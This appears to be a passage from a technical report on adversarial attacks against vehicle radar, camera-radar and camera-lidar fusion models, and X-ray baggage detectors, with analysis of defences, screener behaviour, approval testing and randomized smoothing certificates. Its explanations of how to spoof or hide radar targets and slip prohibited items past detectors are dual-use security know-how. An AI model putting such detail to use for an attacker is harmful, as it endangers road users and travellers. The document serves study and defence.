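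To measure speed, the radar compares successive chirps, often 256 of them in one frame. A car approaching at 10 metres per second moves only 0.2 millimetres in 20 microseconds. That hardly changes the frequency gap, but it shortens the wave's round trip by 0.4 millimetres, about a tenth of a wavelength, and shifts the phase of the echo by about 37°. The speed follows from the phase shift Δφ, the wavelength λ and the time T between chirps:

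v = λ · Δφ / (4πT).

The result is a grid with distance along one side and speed along the other, in which objects appear as peaks. Because reflections from the road and roadside create a background that varies across the grid, the radar compares each cell with the average of its neighbours rather than with a fixed threshold, and reports only the cells that stand out. It then groups neighbouring detections into objects.

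An attacker can exploit this process because an ordinary car radar accepts any signal that resembles an echo of its own chirps. A transmitter that imitates the chirps with a chosen delay and phase creates a false object at a chosen distance and speed. The attacker can hide a real object by adding false clutter around its position in the grid, which raises the local average until the object no longer stands out. Hiding a real object while creating a false one makes the real object seem to move.

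These attacks require precise timing, because an error of 20 nanoseconds misplaces a false object by three metres. The attacker also needs to know the victim radar's sweep settings, which differ from car to car.

### MadRadar and its test setting

Nearly all earlier attacks on FMCW radar assumed that the attacker already knew the victim radar's settings. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023), presented at NDSS in 2024, removed that requirement. Its system listens to the victim's radar, estimates its settings from about six frames, and then transmits false signals. The attacker must still know the positions and speeds of the victim and the target vehicle, and must be in the direction from which the false echo is supposed to come.

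The team tested the system at car radar frequencies only in simulation. Over 90% of 500 simulated attack frames succeeded, and in 90% of the successful frames the false object was within about 1.3 metres of the intended distance. In the simulated hiding attacks, with the attacker 75 metres from the victim, the chance of detecting a real vehicle fell steeply beyond about 25 metres. At shorter distances, where detection is most urgent, the vehicle was harder to hide because its echo was stronger than the attacker's signal. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, likewise lists distance and signal strength among the conditions that limit radar spoofing.

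For the physical tests, the researchers built both the attacking device and the victim radar from programmable radios that cannot transmit above 6 GHz. They ran the tests at 1.5 GHz, about a fiftieth of a real car radar's frequency. The frequency sweep was also much narrower, so the victim radar could not distinguish objects less than about six metres apart. In 100 trials, 90% of false objects appeared within 9.7 metres of the intended distance and 1.8 metres per second of the intended speed.

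The team also tested the system outdoors with real vehicles. In one test, the radar was tracking a car driving away at about 20 mph and lost it as soon as the attack began. In another, a car driving away appeared to the radar to turn round and approach. In the last test, the attacking device was in the boot of one moving car and the victim radar was in another, travelling at about 10 mph. The radar lost the attacker's car and instead showed a vehicle coming towards it.

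Kingery (2024), in *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, an article from the researchers' own university, says the demonstrations used "real-world radar systems in actual cars moving at roadway speeds". The cars were real, but the radar was a laboratory prototype that controlled no brakes or steering, and the team processed its signals afterwards. The tests show that the method works on real radio signals and moving targets, but not how any production car would behave.

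Other work makes an attack at the frequencies car radars use more plausible. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 GHz that made the radars detect several false moving objects and miss real ones. This also casts doubt on Hunt and colleagues' claim to be the first to make objects disappear. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes mmSpoof, a device that reflects a radar's signal back in altered form and worked against commercial car radars at more than 100 metres. In an earlier field experiment on an automated Lincoln MKZ, false radar signals caused the car to make dangerous driving decisions.

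Published road tests of radar spoofing from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and recent work on the remaining obstacles has used simulation. One obstacle is that MadRadar could place false objects only in the attacker's own direction. *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Zhou and Yan, 2025) simulated false objects at chosen angles, with an average angular error of 2.67° and a distance error of 0.45 metres. At 50 metres, an error of 2.67° moves an object sideways by 2.3 metres, enough to put a false car in the wrong lane.

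The most obvious defence is to vary the radar's timing at random. When Hunt and colleagues tried this with shifts of up to about three microseconds, the attacker could no longer place false objects accurately, but could still hide a real vehicle by spreading clutter over about 1,000 metres of range. However, Hunt told Kingery that a radar would immediately detect someone flooding its whole field of view. Random timing would thus force the attacker to use a cruder method that the car is more likely to detect, provided its software looks for such interference. The car can then at least warn the driver or slow down. According to Hunt's team, no commercial radar of this type offered random timing when they did the work.

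### Blurred cameras and corrupted radar

Most of these attacks affect one sensor, so adding a second seems the natural remedy. RAND's study recommended sensor fusion for military surveillance but did not test an attack on a fused system. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported such a test for cars in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Three of the six researchers had also designed the simulated attack on radar angles.

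They tested five published models that combine camera images with radar points. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to everything in view. The inputs came from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from real drives. They altered either the images or the radar points, never both, and did not change the models.

The eight camera perturbations were three kinds of general blur (such as dirt on a lens might cause), four kinds of motion blur, and the distortion from an extra lens held in front of the camera. The motion blur simulated a known attack that uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The three radar perturbations falsified the distances of the points, removed some points, or added false ones.

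The table shows how much worse each model became. The figures are changes in mean average precision for the two detectors, where a negative number is a loss, and increases in average error for the three distance models. Each percentage is relative to the baseline in its own test, because the models' scores on unaltered data differ between the camera and radar tests.

| Model | Weakest vertical motion blur | Strongest vertical motion blur | Radar distances off by 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
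|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection) | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN (detection) | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA (distance), two sets of results | +37% and +48% | +116% and +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave (distance) | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN (distance) | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% |

In every model, the weakest vertical blur reduced performance more than the strongest radar perturbation. False radar points also had little effect. Adding 50% more lowered CRN's precision by 7% and RADIANT's by 2%, while adding 10% slightly raised both scores. The 251% increase in error that Zhou and colleagues highlight under the weakest blur comes from the most fragile of the three distance models.

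They attribute the asymmetry to how the models use their inputs. A camera image has information at every pixel, while the radar in nuScenes returns comparatively few points. The detectors typically propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. The distance models also discard or give less weight to radar points that they cannot confidently link to part of the image. Much of the false radar data therefore never reaches the output, and the intact image supplies most of what the model needs.

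If the camera misses a car, however, the radar echo has no proposal to match, and this filtering may discard a correct measurement. The radar results alone do not show this problem. Losing 70% of the radar points hardly hurt these models, which also suggests that they gained little from the radar. Comparing them with camera-only versions of the same models would show how much they gained.

The experiment may also understate what a radar attacker could do. The researchers measured the perturbations as a share of all radar points, but an attacker like MadRadar's would remove the points belonging to one car, or add a false car that moves convincingly from frame to frame. Removing one car out of twenty would barely change an average score but could still cause a crash. Blurred images and false distances also have no common scale, so the size of the gap depends partly on the perturbation strengths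 the researchers chose. They did not optimise the perturbations against the models, so an attacker who did might cause more damage through either sensor.

### When a second sensor helps

Suppose a fused model estimates distance as a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the camera and 10% on the radar, and the car ahead is 30 metres away. If an attack doubles only the camera's estimate, to 60 metres, the model's estimate is 57 metres. If the attack doubles only the radar's reading, the model's estimate is 33 metres. The same model therefore looks fragile or robust depending on which sensor is attacked. Equal weights would give 45 metres in both cases, which reduces the error from the camera attack but increases the error from the radar attack.

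Training tends to give the camera more weight than the radar because it rewards accuracy on ordinary data, where the camera is usually right and carries more detail. It does not teach the model what to do when the camera is wrong and the radar is right. The camera's weaknesses therefore become the model's, and an attacker who knows this will target the camera.

A second sensor helps much more if the software compares the two readings before combining them. Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the difference between the readings by the sum of their usual uncertainties. If the camera is normally accurate to four metres and the radar to one, a disagreement of 30 metres is six times that sum, which ordinary error would rarely produce. The software could then give the suspect sensor's readings less weight or stop using them.

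Comparing the sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. An attacked camera's confidence can stay high, so its uncertainty estimate may not help. Zhou and colleagues propose predicting the current scene from earlier frames and checking which sensor's output differs from the prediction. RAND drew a similar lesson from the fatal Uber crash, where the software kept erasing its record of the pedestrian's movements. Zhou and colleagues have not built or tested any of these defences.

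It is also unclear what the car should do when its sensors disagree. As in RAND's scenario, reacting to a detection by any single sensor causes more false alarms, while requiring the sensors to agree makes objects easier to hide. A false alarm can make the car brake suddenly, and the right choice may differ between a motorway and a car park.

The second sensor must also work in the conditions of the attack. Miroslav Pajic, one of MadRadar's designers, gave Kingery the example of a car whose cruise control wrongly registers that the vehicle ahead is speeding up. At night, he said, the cameras might detect the mistake too late. Fog and glare have a similar effect, and an attacker can wait for them.

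### Certificates for turned and shifted vehicles

Two sensors also stop being independent when one physical change affects both. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier attacks that defeated models combining a camera with lidar. In *COMMIT*, they present what they describe as the first robustness certificates for such models. The certificates cover rotating the vehicle ahead by up to 30° in either direction, or moving it to any distance between 10 and 15 metres. Either change alters both the image and the lidar points.

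A norm-based budget is little use here because even a slight turn changes thousands of pixels. COMMIT instead describes the change by a single number, the angle or the distance, and divides its range into small steps of 0.1° or one centimetre. At each step it runs the model on 1,000 noisy copies of the input, with separate noise for the image and the lidar points. This is a form of randomised smoothing, which gives a proven limit on how far the median output can move for a given change in the input. If the inputs at neighbouring steps are similar enough, the guarantee also covers the angles or distances between them.

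For the rotation range, this takes 600,000 noisy samples per scene, though a developer can do the work before the car is sold. The certificate holds with 95% confidence and applies to the smoothed model, not the original. It also depends on the assumption that within each small step the input never changes by more than it does at the ends, which Huang and colleagues tested by experiment but did not prove.

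The tests covered 62 scenes for each change, all from one town in the driving simulator CARLA, with images of only 64 by 87 pixels. Each scene could receive a detection certificate, which means that the model always reports the vehicle with at least 80% confidence. It could also receive a position certificate, which means that the predicted box always overlaps the true one by at least half, measured as their shared volume divided by their combined volume.

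| Model | Sensors | Rotation to 30°: detection | Rotation to 30°: position | Shift, 10–15 m: detection | Shift, 10–15 m: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's summary reports that, under rotation, COMMIT certified detection in all scenes and position in 53.23% of them, but the two figures come from different models. FocalsConv had certified detection in every scene and certified position in none, while CLOCs had each in about half of the scenes. A car needs both, since it cannot brake correctly for a vehicle if it has the position wrong. Under shifts, MVX-Net, another fused model, had certified detection in 85.5% of scenes and certified position in none.

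Huang and colleagues conclude that fused models are more robust than single-sensor ones. This is true of CLOCs for position over the full ranges, but the detection results are mixed. The camera-only MonoCon detected better than CLOCs under rotation and better than FocalsConv under shifts. Huang's team suspects that FocalsConv relies heavily on image features, which would be the same weakness Zhou's team found in camera-radar models. SECOND's zeros for detection occurred because its confidence stayed below the 80% threshold, even though it placed its boxes well enough to earn position certificates in every scene for rotations up to 20°.

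A missing certificate does not prove that an attack exists. Under the full range of rotations, the smoothed CLOCs model kept an adequate bounding box in 98.4% of scenes at the worst angle found by a search in steps of 0.01°, but only 53.2% of scenes could be certified. Most of the difference probably arises because the proof is conservative.

The bounds leave out most of what an attacker would try, including stickers, paint, patches, a blurred lens, false lidar points and a load that changes the vehicle's shape. They also assume that the camera and the lidar observe the same rotation or shift, so they do not cover an attack on one sensor alone. The test did not include radar or a vehicle that rotates and shifts at once. The researchers set the upper limit at 15 metres, which a car covers in about one second at 50 km/h, because every model became much worse at that distance.

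Within those bounds, the certificate is more relevant to ordinary traffic than to sabotage. A vehicle turned by 20° is usually changing lanes or pulling out of a side road, and a hostile driver has little to gain from choosing the angle precisely. If someone repeated the work with real sensors and full-size images, a manufacturer could use such a result as evidence that its model handles these manoeuvres.

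## X-ray baggage screening

Airport checkpoints are far more controlled than roads or battlefields. Every bag passes through a scanner at close range, and staff can open any bag they find suspicious. X-rays pass through paint and paper, so the printed patterns used against cameras do not work against X-ray scanners.

### How a scanner forms an image

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the bag to sensors on the other side. The intensity that reaches them through an object of thickness x is

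I = I₀ · exp(−μx).

Here I₀ is the intensity before the bag, and μ is the object's attenuation coefficient, which depends on its density, its atoms and the energy of the X-rays. A single reading cannot distinguish a thick piece of plastic from a thin sheet of metal. Many scanners therefore measure at two energies and compare the results:

R = ln(I₀/I) at low energy ÷ ln(I₀/I) at high energy = μ_low ÷ μ_high.

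The thickness cancels out, so R depends only on the material. Suppose a plastic block lets through 36.8% of the low-energy beam and 44.9% of the high-energy beam, which gives R = 1.25. A block twice as thick lets through 13.5% and 20.2%, and R is still 1.25. A metal sheet might let through the same 36.8% at low energy but 60.7% at high energy, which gives R = 2. Software converts these values into colours, typically orange for organic materials, blue for metals and green for mixtures.

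When objects overlap, the logarithms for each object add. With the plastic block in front of the metal sheet, R is (1.0 + 1.0) ÷ (0.8 + 0.5), or about 1.54, which matches neither material. *XSeg* (2026), which presents a collection of X-ray images with outlined contraband, calls the resulting colour distortion a basic limitation of current detectors.

Printing also fails because, by the same formula, a ten-micrometre layer of ink with the same attenuation coefficient as the five-centimetre plastic block absorbs about 0.02% of the beam. An attacker therefore has to add a solid object, and the other contents of the bag may overlap it in the image.

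Newer checkpoints use computed tomography (CT), which combines views from many directions into a three-dimensional image. According to Community Impact's *New scanning technology planned for Dallas Fort Worth International Airport in 2026* (2025), US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers can rotate this image while AI marks potential threats.

The software examines the image first, and airports differ in what happens next. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes two common arrangements. In one, the software puts a red frame around any suspicious area, and a screener looks at every image and decides whether the bag needs a search. In the other, every bag that triggers an alarm goes straight to a hand search or a test for traces of explosives.

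### X-Adv and its physical test

*X-Adv* (Liu, Guo et al., 2023) is the main study of physical attacks on baggage detectors. The attacker packs a few small objects, optimised on a substitute model, in the same bag as a prohibited item. Together the objects fill about 2% of the image. They must not cover the item, since inspectors can easily spot simple shielding. *X-Adv* tests both a white-box attacker and one who knows only the target model's task. The attack usually aims for any wrong label, but one version tries to make the detector report nothing.

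The digital tests used two public datasets. OPIXray has 8,885 artificially composed images of five kinds of cutting tool, and HiXray has 45,364 images from airport scanners. The table gives mean average precision, out of 100, for four detectors on OPIXray under white-box attack.

| Detector | No added objects | Objects without optimisation | Optimised objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.2 | 61.5 | 19.2 |
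| Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 53.1 | 23.3 |
| DOAM | 74.0 | 67.8 | 23.1 |
| LIM | 73.1 | 66.4 | 22.5 |

Extra clutter accounts for only 6 to 12 points of the loss, so most of the effect comes from the optimisation. The average loss on HiXray was smaller, about 30 points, and the attack hardly affected large items such as laptops.

For the physical test, the researchers made the objects, packed them with ordinary belongings and recorded 80 images on a commercial scanner of a type common at stations and airports. They had optimised the objects on DOAM, but the attack transferred well to Faster R-CNN, whose score fell from 95.4 to 24.7. The score rose to 57.4 with small shifts and rotations of the objects, and to 75.6 with random positions. Because bags get jostled, an attacker could probably expect results closer to these last two scores.

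Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner, but its recognition software is a trade secret, so they ran their own detectors on its images. They had trained these detectors on 4,537 other images from the same type of machine. Their claim to have attacked a commercial inspection system is therefore true only of the scanner. It is unknown how well the attack would transfer to a manufacturer's software. The road tests of altered traffic signs are a reason for caution, because attacks that often transferred between research models rarely worked on production cars.

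Mean average precision is also a poor measure of danger at a checkpoint. The score falls if the detector mistakes one kind of knife for another, but the screener still sees a frame around a knife. The version of the attack that tries to make the detector report nothing looked weaker by this measure, with a score of 38.8 on DOAM compared with 23.1 for the usual version, but it caused more missed items (1,632 compared with 1,274).

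Liu's team tested three defences. Training DOAM on images with random coloured patches raised its score under attack from 23.1 to 46.7 and barely lowered its score on clean images. Adversarial training of an SSD detector against X-Adv gave a score of 53.5 under attack, but training against PGD helped little, which was also true of the radar classifiers.

The third defence was a separate classifier to detect attacks. It labelled only 57% to 77% of images correctly, and the researchers concluded that it does not generalise. However, in their results it scored a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 96% of the time. This suggests that it separates the two kinds well but its alarm threshold is wrong, which a developer could correct with some examples of the new attack.

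Physical attacks on baggage detectors more recent than X-Adv are hard to find. *CRaFT-XDet*, a November 2026 paper on a detector for dual-energy images, still cites X-Adv, which is more than three years old. *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection* (Wang and Bhowmik, 2020) noted that airports already used CT widely while most research on detectors used flat images, and X-Adv also uses flat images. CT produces a three-dimensional image that separates objects that overlap in a flat one, which might make added objects less effective as attacks, but this needs testing.

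### Ten threats in a million bags

An airport would struggle to notice such an attack from its own records. Suppose that ten of a million bags contain a threat, and that the detector raises an alarm on 90% of threats and 5% of harmless bags. It then raises about 50,000 alarms, nine of them correct. If all ten carriers use an attack that halves the detection rate, the number of alarms falls by four or five. This drop is far too small to see, because the number of false alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 218 (√(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95)). The records also omit missed threats, since nobody knows about them.

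Airports measure detection by inserting stored pictures of weapons into the images of real bags, a method called threat image projection, and by sending covert testers through the checkpoint with simulated threats. Huegli and colleagues put the resulting share of bags with an apparent threat at 2% to 4%. Inserted pictures show whether screeners are alert, but a stored picture of an ordinary gun cannot show how the detector responds to an attack. Covert testers could measure that response by carrying adversarial objects, and would expect about nine alarms in twenty tests instead of eighteen.

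### How screeners respond to alarms

Screeners learn to distrust alarms because nearly all of them are false, and to trust the machine when it raises no alarm because it is then almost always right. Huegli's team measured both habits in a simulation with 100 professional screeners, excluding two from the analysis. The screeners looked for weapons and simulated explosives inside electronic devices. Most worked with an explosives alarm that caught 75% of the explosives and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless images.

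When the devices were in separate trays, screeners dismissed 42% of the correct alarms and missed 60% of the explosives that the machine had missed. When the devices were inside bags, which made the images harder to read, the figures rose to 54% and 82%. Screener and machine together found about half of the explosives in trays and about 40% of those in bags, whereas the machine alone would have found 75%. The researchers therefore recommend searching every bag that triggers an explosives alarm. This would mean more searches, because screeners also correctly dismissed about nine in ten false alarms.

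These rates are uncertain because each screener saw only four explosives without an alarm. Explosives also appeared in 4.2% of images, far more often than in real baggage, so screeners at a real checkpoint might trust alarms even less.

The rates for bags can still show how the checkpoint's arrangement changes the effect of an attack. The table applies them to the ten threats above, assuming that a search always finds the threat and that screeners respond to an attacked bag as to any other.

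| Arrangement | Threats found, no attack | Threats found, detection halved |
|---|---|---|
| Screener views every bag and can dismiss alarms | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Screener views only bags with alarms and can dismiss them | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Staff search every bag with an alarm, screener views the rest | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Staff search every bag with an alarm, nobody views the rest | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Having screeners view the bags that the machine has cleared finds one extra threat per million bags under attack, but only 0.2 without an attack. An airport that uses ordinary tests to decide whether to keep this human check will therefore undervalue it. In the table, letting screeners dismiss alarms leads to more missed threats than leaving cleared bags unviewed, even under attack, but preventing those misses would require about 50,000 searches.

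Some airports can now stop having people check the bags that software clears. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reports that the company's AI-based detector can be used for "alarm-only" screening, in which people see only the images that trigger an alarm. According to a company release carried by AAP, SeeTrue's software can be used the same way. Liu and colleagues said an attacker would still struggle to get a weapon past human inspectors, and advised airport checkpoints to keep using them. Alarm-only screening removes that protection for every bag the software clears.

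There is still a reasonable case for it. In the example, a screener would study 50,000 images instead of a million, and one in about 5,600 would contain a threat instead of one in 100,000. Having more time per image and seeing threats more often could both improve the screener's performance, and the table does not account for this.

The findings on explosives may not apply to knives, which X-Adv's physical test used. Screeners in the 2022 study detected guns and knives well, but the machine never marked those items, so screeners had no reason to rely on it to find them. If the software were also designed to detect knives, screeners might come to assume that an unmarked bag contains none.

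An attack that produces a false alarm elsewhere in the image could also distract screeners. In a simulation reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), professional screeners missed more knives when an explosives alarm pointed to the wrong part of the bag. If staff had to search every bag with an alarm, this kind of attack would mostly backfire, because the false alarm would lead to a search.

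### Laboratory tests and approval

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of national aviation authorities, runs the European test programme. A manufacturer applies for a test, ECAC assigns the equipment to a test centre, the centre tests it using a common method, and a management group endorses the report. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* explains that equipment must pass before it can receive EU approval. ECAC states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, although trade news often calls a pass "ECAC certification". National authorities decide what their airports may use.

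The European Commission (2023) amended its aviation security rules to cover software that detects prohibited items, and ECAC now publishes a list of products that have passed. The TSA joined the European programme in June 2025 as an associated authority, but the United States also has its own tests. Krenzien, in *Transportation Security Laboratory Overview*, describes that government laboratory as the only one designated for TSA certification testing. US detection standards specify which items a machine must detect, the minimum detection rate and the maximum false-alarm rate, according to *Aviation Security* (2019) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Hallowell (2008) told Congress that the original 1992 explosives standard also covered the number of bags per hour and particular types and configurations of explosive.

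None of these public accounts describes a test in which someone optimises a bag's contents against the algorithm. The detailed methods are not public, so the laboratories may run such tests without disclosing them. NIST intends its taxonomy of attacks to inform future standards, but it is general guidance and does not specify a test for baggage scanners. Detection and false-alarm rates measured on ordinary threats cannot replace adversarial testing, since every detector that X-Adv targeted performed much better before the attack.

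A basic adversarial test would not be hard to add. Liu's team scanned 210 arrangements of items, first without adversarial objects and then with one to four of them, and DOAM's score fell from 91.7 to 27.5. A test centre could repeat this on a manufacturer's actual software, which Liu's team could not obtain. The centre would need to optimise new objects for each product, because a fixed set would mainly reward developers who had trained on it.

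Checks after installation are weaker than those before it. GAO reported that when the US Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of installed trace detectors and bottle scanners in 2015 and 2016, some no longer met the requirements. The TSA cannot test machines at airports with explosives or imitations of them, so it measures the performance of components instead, including image quality. Measuring image quality does little to show whether the software that interprets the images can withstand an attack. As of February 2026, GAO considered its recommendation on checks after installation only partly addressed.

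Approval can also delay a defence. ECAC (2026) lists each product by its exact algorithm version, scanner model and trays, and a pass is valid only for that configuration. This stops a manufacturer from replacing a tested detector with an untested one. But a detector retrained to resist a new attack is also a new version, and until it passes, airports may have to keep using the version that the attack defeats.

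## Randomized smoothing as a guarantee

When a detector must be retrained and approved again after each new attack, defences lag behind attacks. A robustness certificate could prevent this because it covers every attack within its perturbation budget, including those not yet invented. Randomised smoothing is the most widely used way to certify large neural networks. It treats the network as a black box, whereas deterministic verification analyses the network's internal calculations and is practical mainly for small networks.

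### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

Every pixel receives its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.5 is half the brightness range, far larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. An attack shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but if the shift is small, the old and new distributions overlap heavily and the vote should come out the same. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated the largest shift that is guaranteed to leave the vote unchanged.

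With two classes, A and B, the smoothed classifier returns A at x if f returns A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half. If an attacker changes x to x + δ, the smoothed classifier still returns A as long as f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The defender knows nothing about f except p, so the proof must hold for the worst-case f with that value of p.

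Such an f returns A on as little of the shifted cloud as possible. It therefore returns A on points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one, until these make up a share p of the original cloud. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, f should select points by the ratio of their density in the original cloud to their density in the shifted one, highest first. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The least favourable f is therefore a linear classifier, which returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and B on the other.

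The rest of the argument takes place along a single line. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For a share p of the original cloud to lie on the A side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so the share of copies that f assigns to A is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ ).

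This is more than half whenever ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With more than two classes, the general formula is R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the runner-up's share of the votes. Most researchers use the simpler version, which assumes the worst case, where the runner-up gets all the remaining votes.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds for a network of any size. It also holds against an attacker who knows the whole model, as long as new noise is drawn each time. Cohen et al. proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because for any perturbation larger than R, some classifier with the same p changes its answer.

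### A reflector outside the radius

If the noise level is 0.5 and the top class has at least 99% of the vote, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 1.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. An attack of L2 size 1.0 would leave the top class with at least about 63% of the vote.

On a radar image of 128 by 128 pixels, this radius covers any change to a single pixel, or a change of 0.5 to each of five pixels. If the attacker spreads the change evenly across the whole image, the radius covers about 0.009 per pixel, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps.

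A corner reflector that changes a spot of 5 by 5 pixels by 0.5 per pixel has an L2 size of √(25 × 0.5²) = 2.5, which is well outside the certified radius. The certificate therefore doesn't establish whether the reflector would fool the classifier. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of images and within twice the radius for 53%. The reflector is at 2.15 times the radius, but it alters only 25 pixels, while their attack could alter every pixel.

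For the guarantee to cover the reflector at the same noise level, the network could misclassify no more than about three in ten million noisy copies. Doubling the noise level to 1.0 lowers the share it must classify correctly to 99.4%, but noise as large as the full brightness range would obscure much of the vehicle.

### Sampling, confidence and abstentions

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it. Cohen and his co-authors first run the network on 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. They then count how often that class comes up in 100,000 fresh copies, because its share of the first 100 tends to be slightly higher than its true probability. From the count they calculate a lower bound on p, with a probability of at most 0.001 that the true value is lower. If the bound is more than half, the procedure returns the class and a radius; otherwise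 it abstains.

In the worked example, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must agree for the lower bound to reach 0.99. The error probability applies to each image separately, so 1,000 certified images may include one false certificate on average.

The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, that bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8 times the noise level. At a noise level of 0.5, the cap is 1.9, which is too small to certify any classifier against the 5 by 5 spot. A certificate against that spot would take at least 24 million copies, all in agreement.

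On ImageNet, a prediction without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies per image, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make abstentions far more common. A change slightly smaller than the radius can push the top class's share down to just over half, so close that the smoothed classifier abstains. Its true answer has not changed, but the operator does not receive it. In RAND's scenario, where analysts look only at positive detections, an abstention would hide the asset as effectively as a wrong answer unless someone also reviewed the images on which the classifier abstained.

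### Paying for each certificate

*RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or about 110 seconds per image. An analyst who studies a few satellite images a day could wait that long, but a car could not. Even a recent test with 10,000 samples on tiny CIFAR-10 images took 14 seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 195 metres in that time.

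*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. The method runs the network once and uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of the noise. The paper gives a theoretical justification for the resulting certificates, but the certificates depend on how well the approximation fits the network, whereas the original proof requires no assumptions about the network.

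*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the smoothing certificate with a test that needs less computation, and sets the test's threshold using a sample of ordinary images. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test needed 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000. It accepted 56.1% of images, while full smoothing certified 70.1%.

The guarantee holds only on average. In this test, the method let at most 5% of future inputs pass with an answer that an attack had changed. For a radar that sees ten vehicle classes equally often, that limit would permit failures on half of all T-72 images if the other nine classes never failed, which would benefit an attacker who uses T-72s.

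### ImageNet results from 2019 to 2026

The 2019 classifiers were certifiably correct on 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, and on 12% at a radius of 3. Much of the progress since then has come from removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The proof still applies because f can be any procedure, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

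In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) noticed that the denoiser's mistakes produce images unlike the classifier's training data. They searched for the most damaging of these mistakes and trained the classifier on them. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026) let the noise level vary from image to image and compared the result with fixed noise levels. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

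| Method | Noise level | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best for each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Best for each radius | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| Diffusion denoising, in tests by Sun and colleagues, 2026 | 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% | – |
| Diffusion denoising, in tests by Sun and colleagues, 2026 | 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% | – |
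| Dual smoothing, Sun and colleagues, 2026 | 0.5 or 1.0, set for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | – |

The gains since 2019 are large, but the best figures are the least certain. Hedayatnia's team tested only 100 images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The top two rows also combine several models, because the best noise level differs by radius, but an operator has to choose one noise level in advance. The result at a radius of 2.0 is 0% because using 10,000 samples caps the certified radius at 3.2 times the noise level, or 1.6.

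Smoothing also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) started with a classifier that scored 88.6% without noise. The best of the variants they compared scored 70.0% at a noise level of 1.0 and 48.0% at 2.0. They say the attacks that smoothing can certify against are still small. A radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by eight brightness steps each.

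### A radar classifier without noise training

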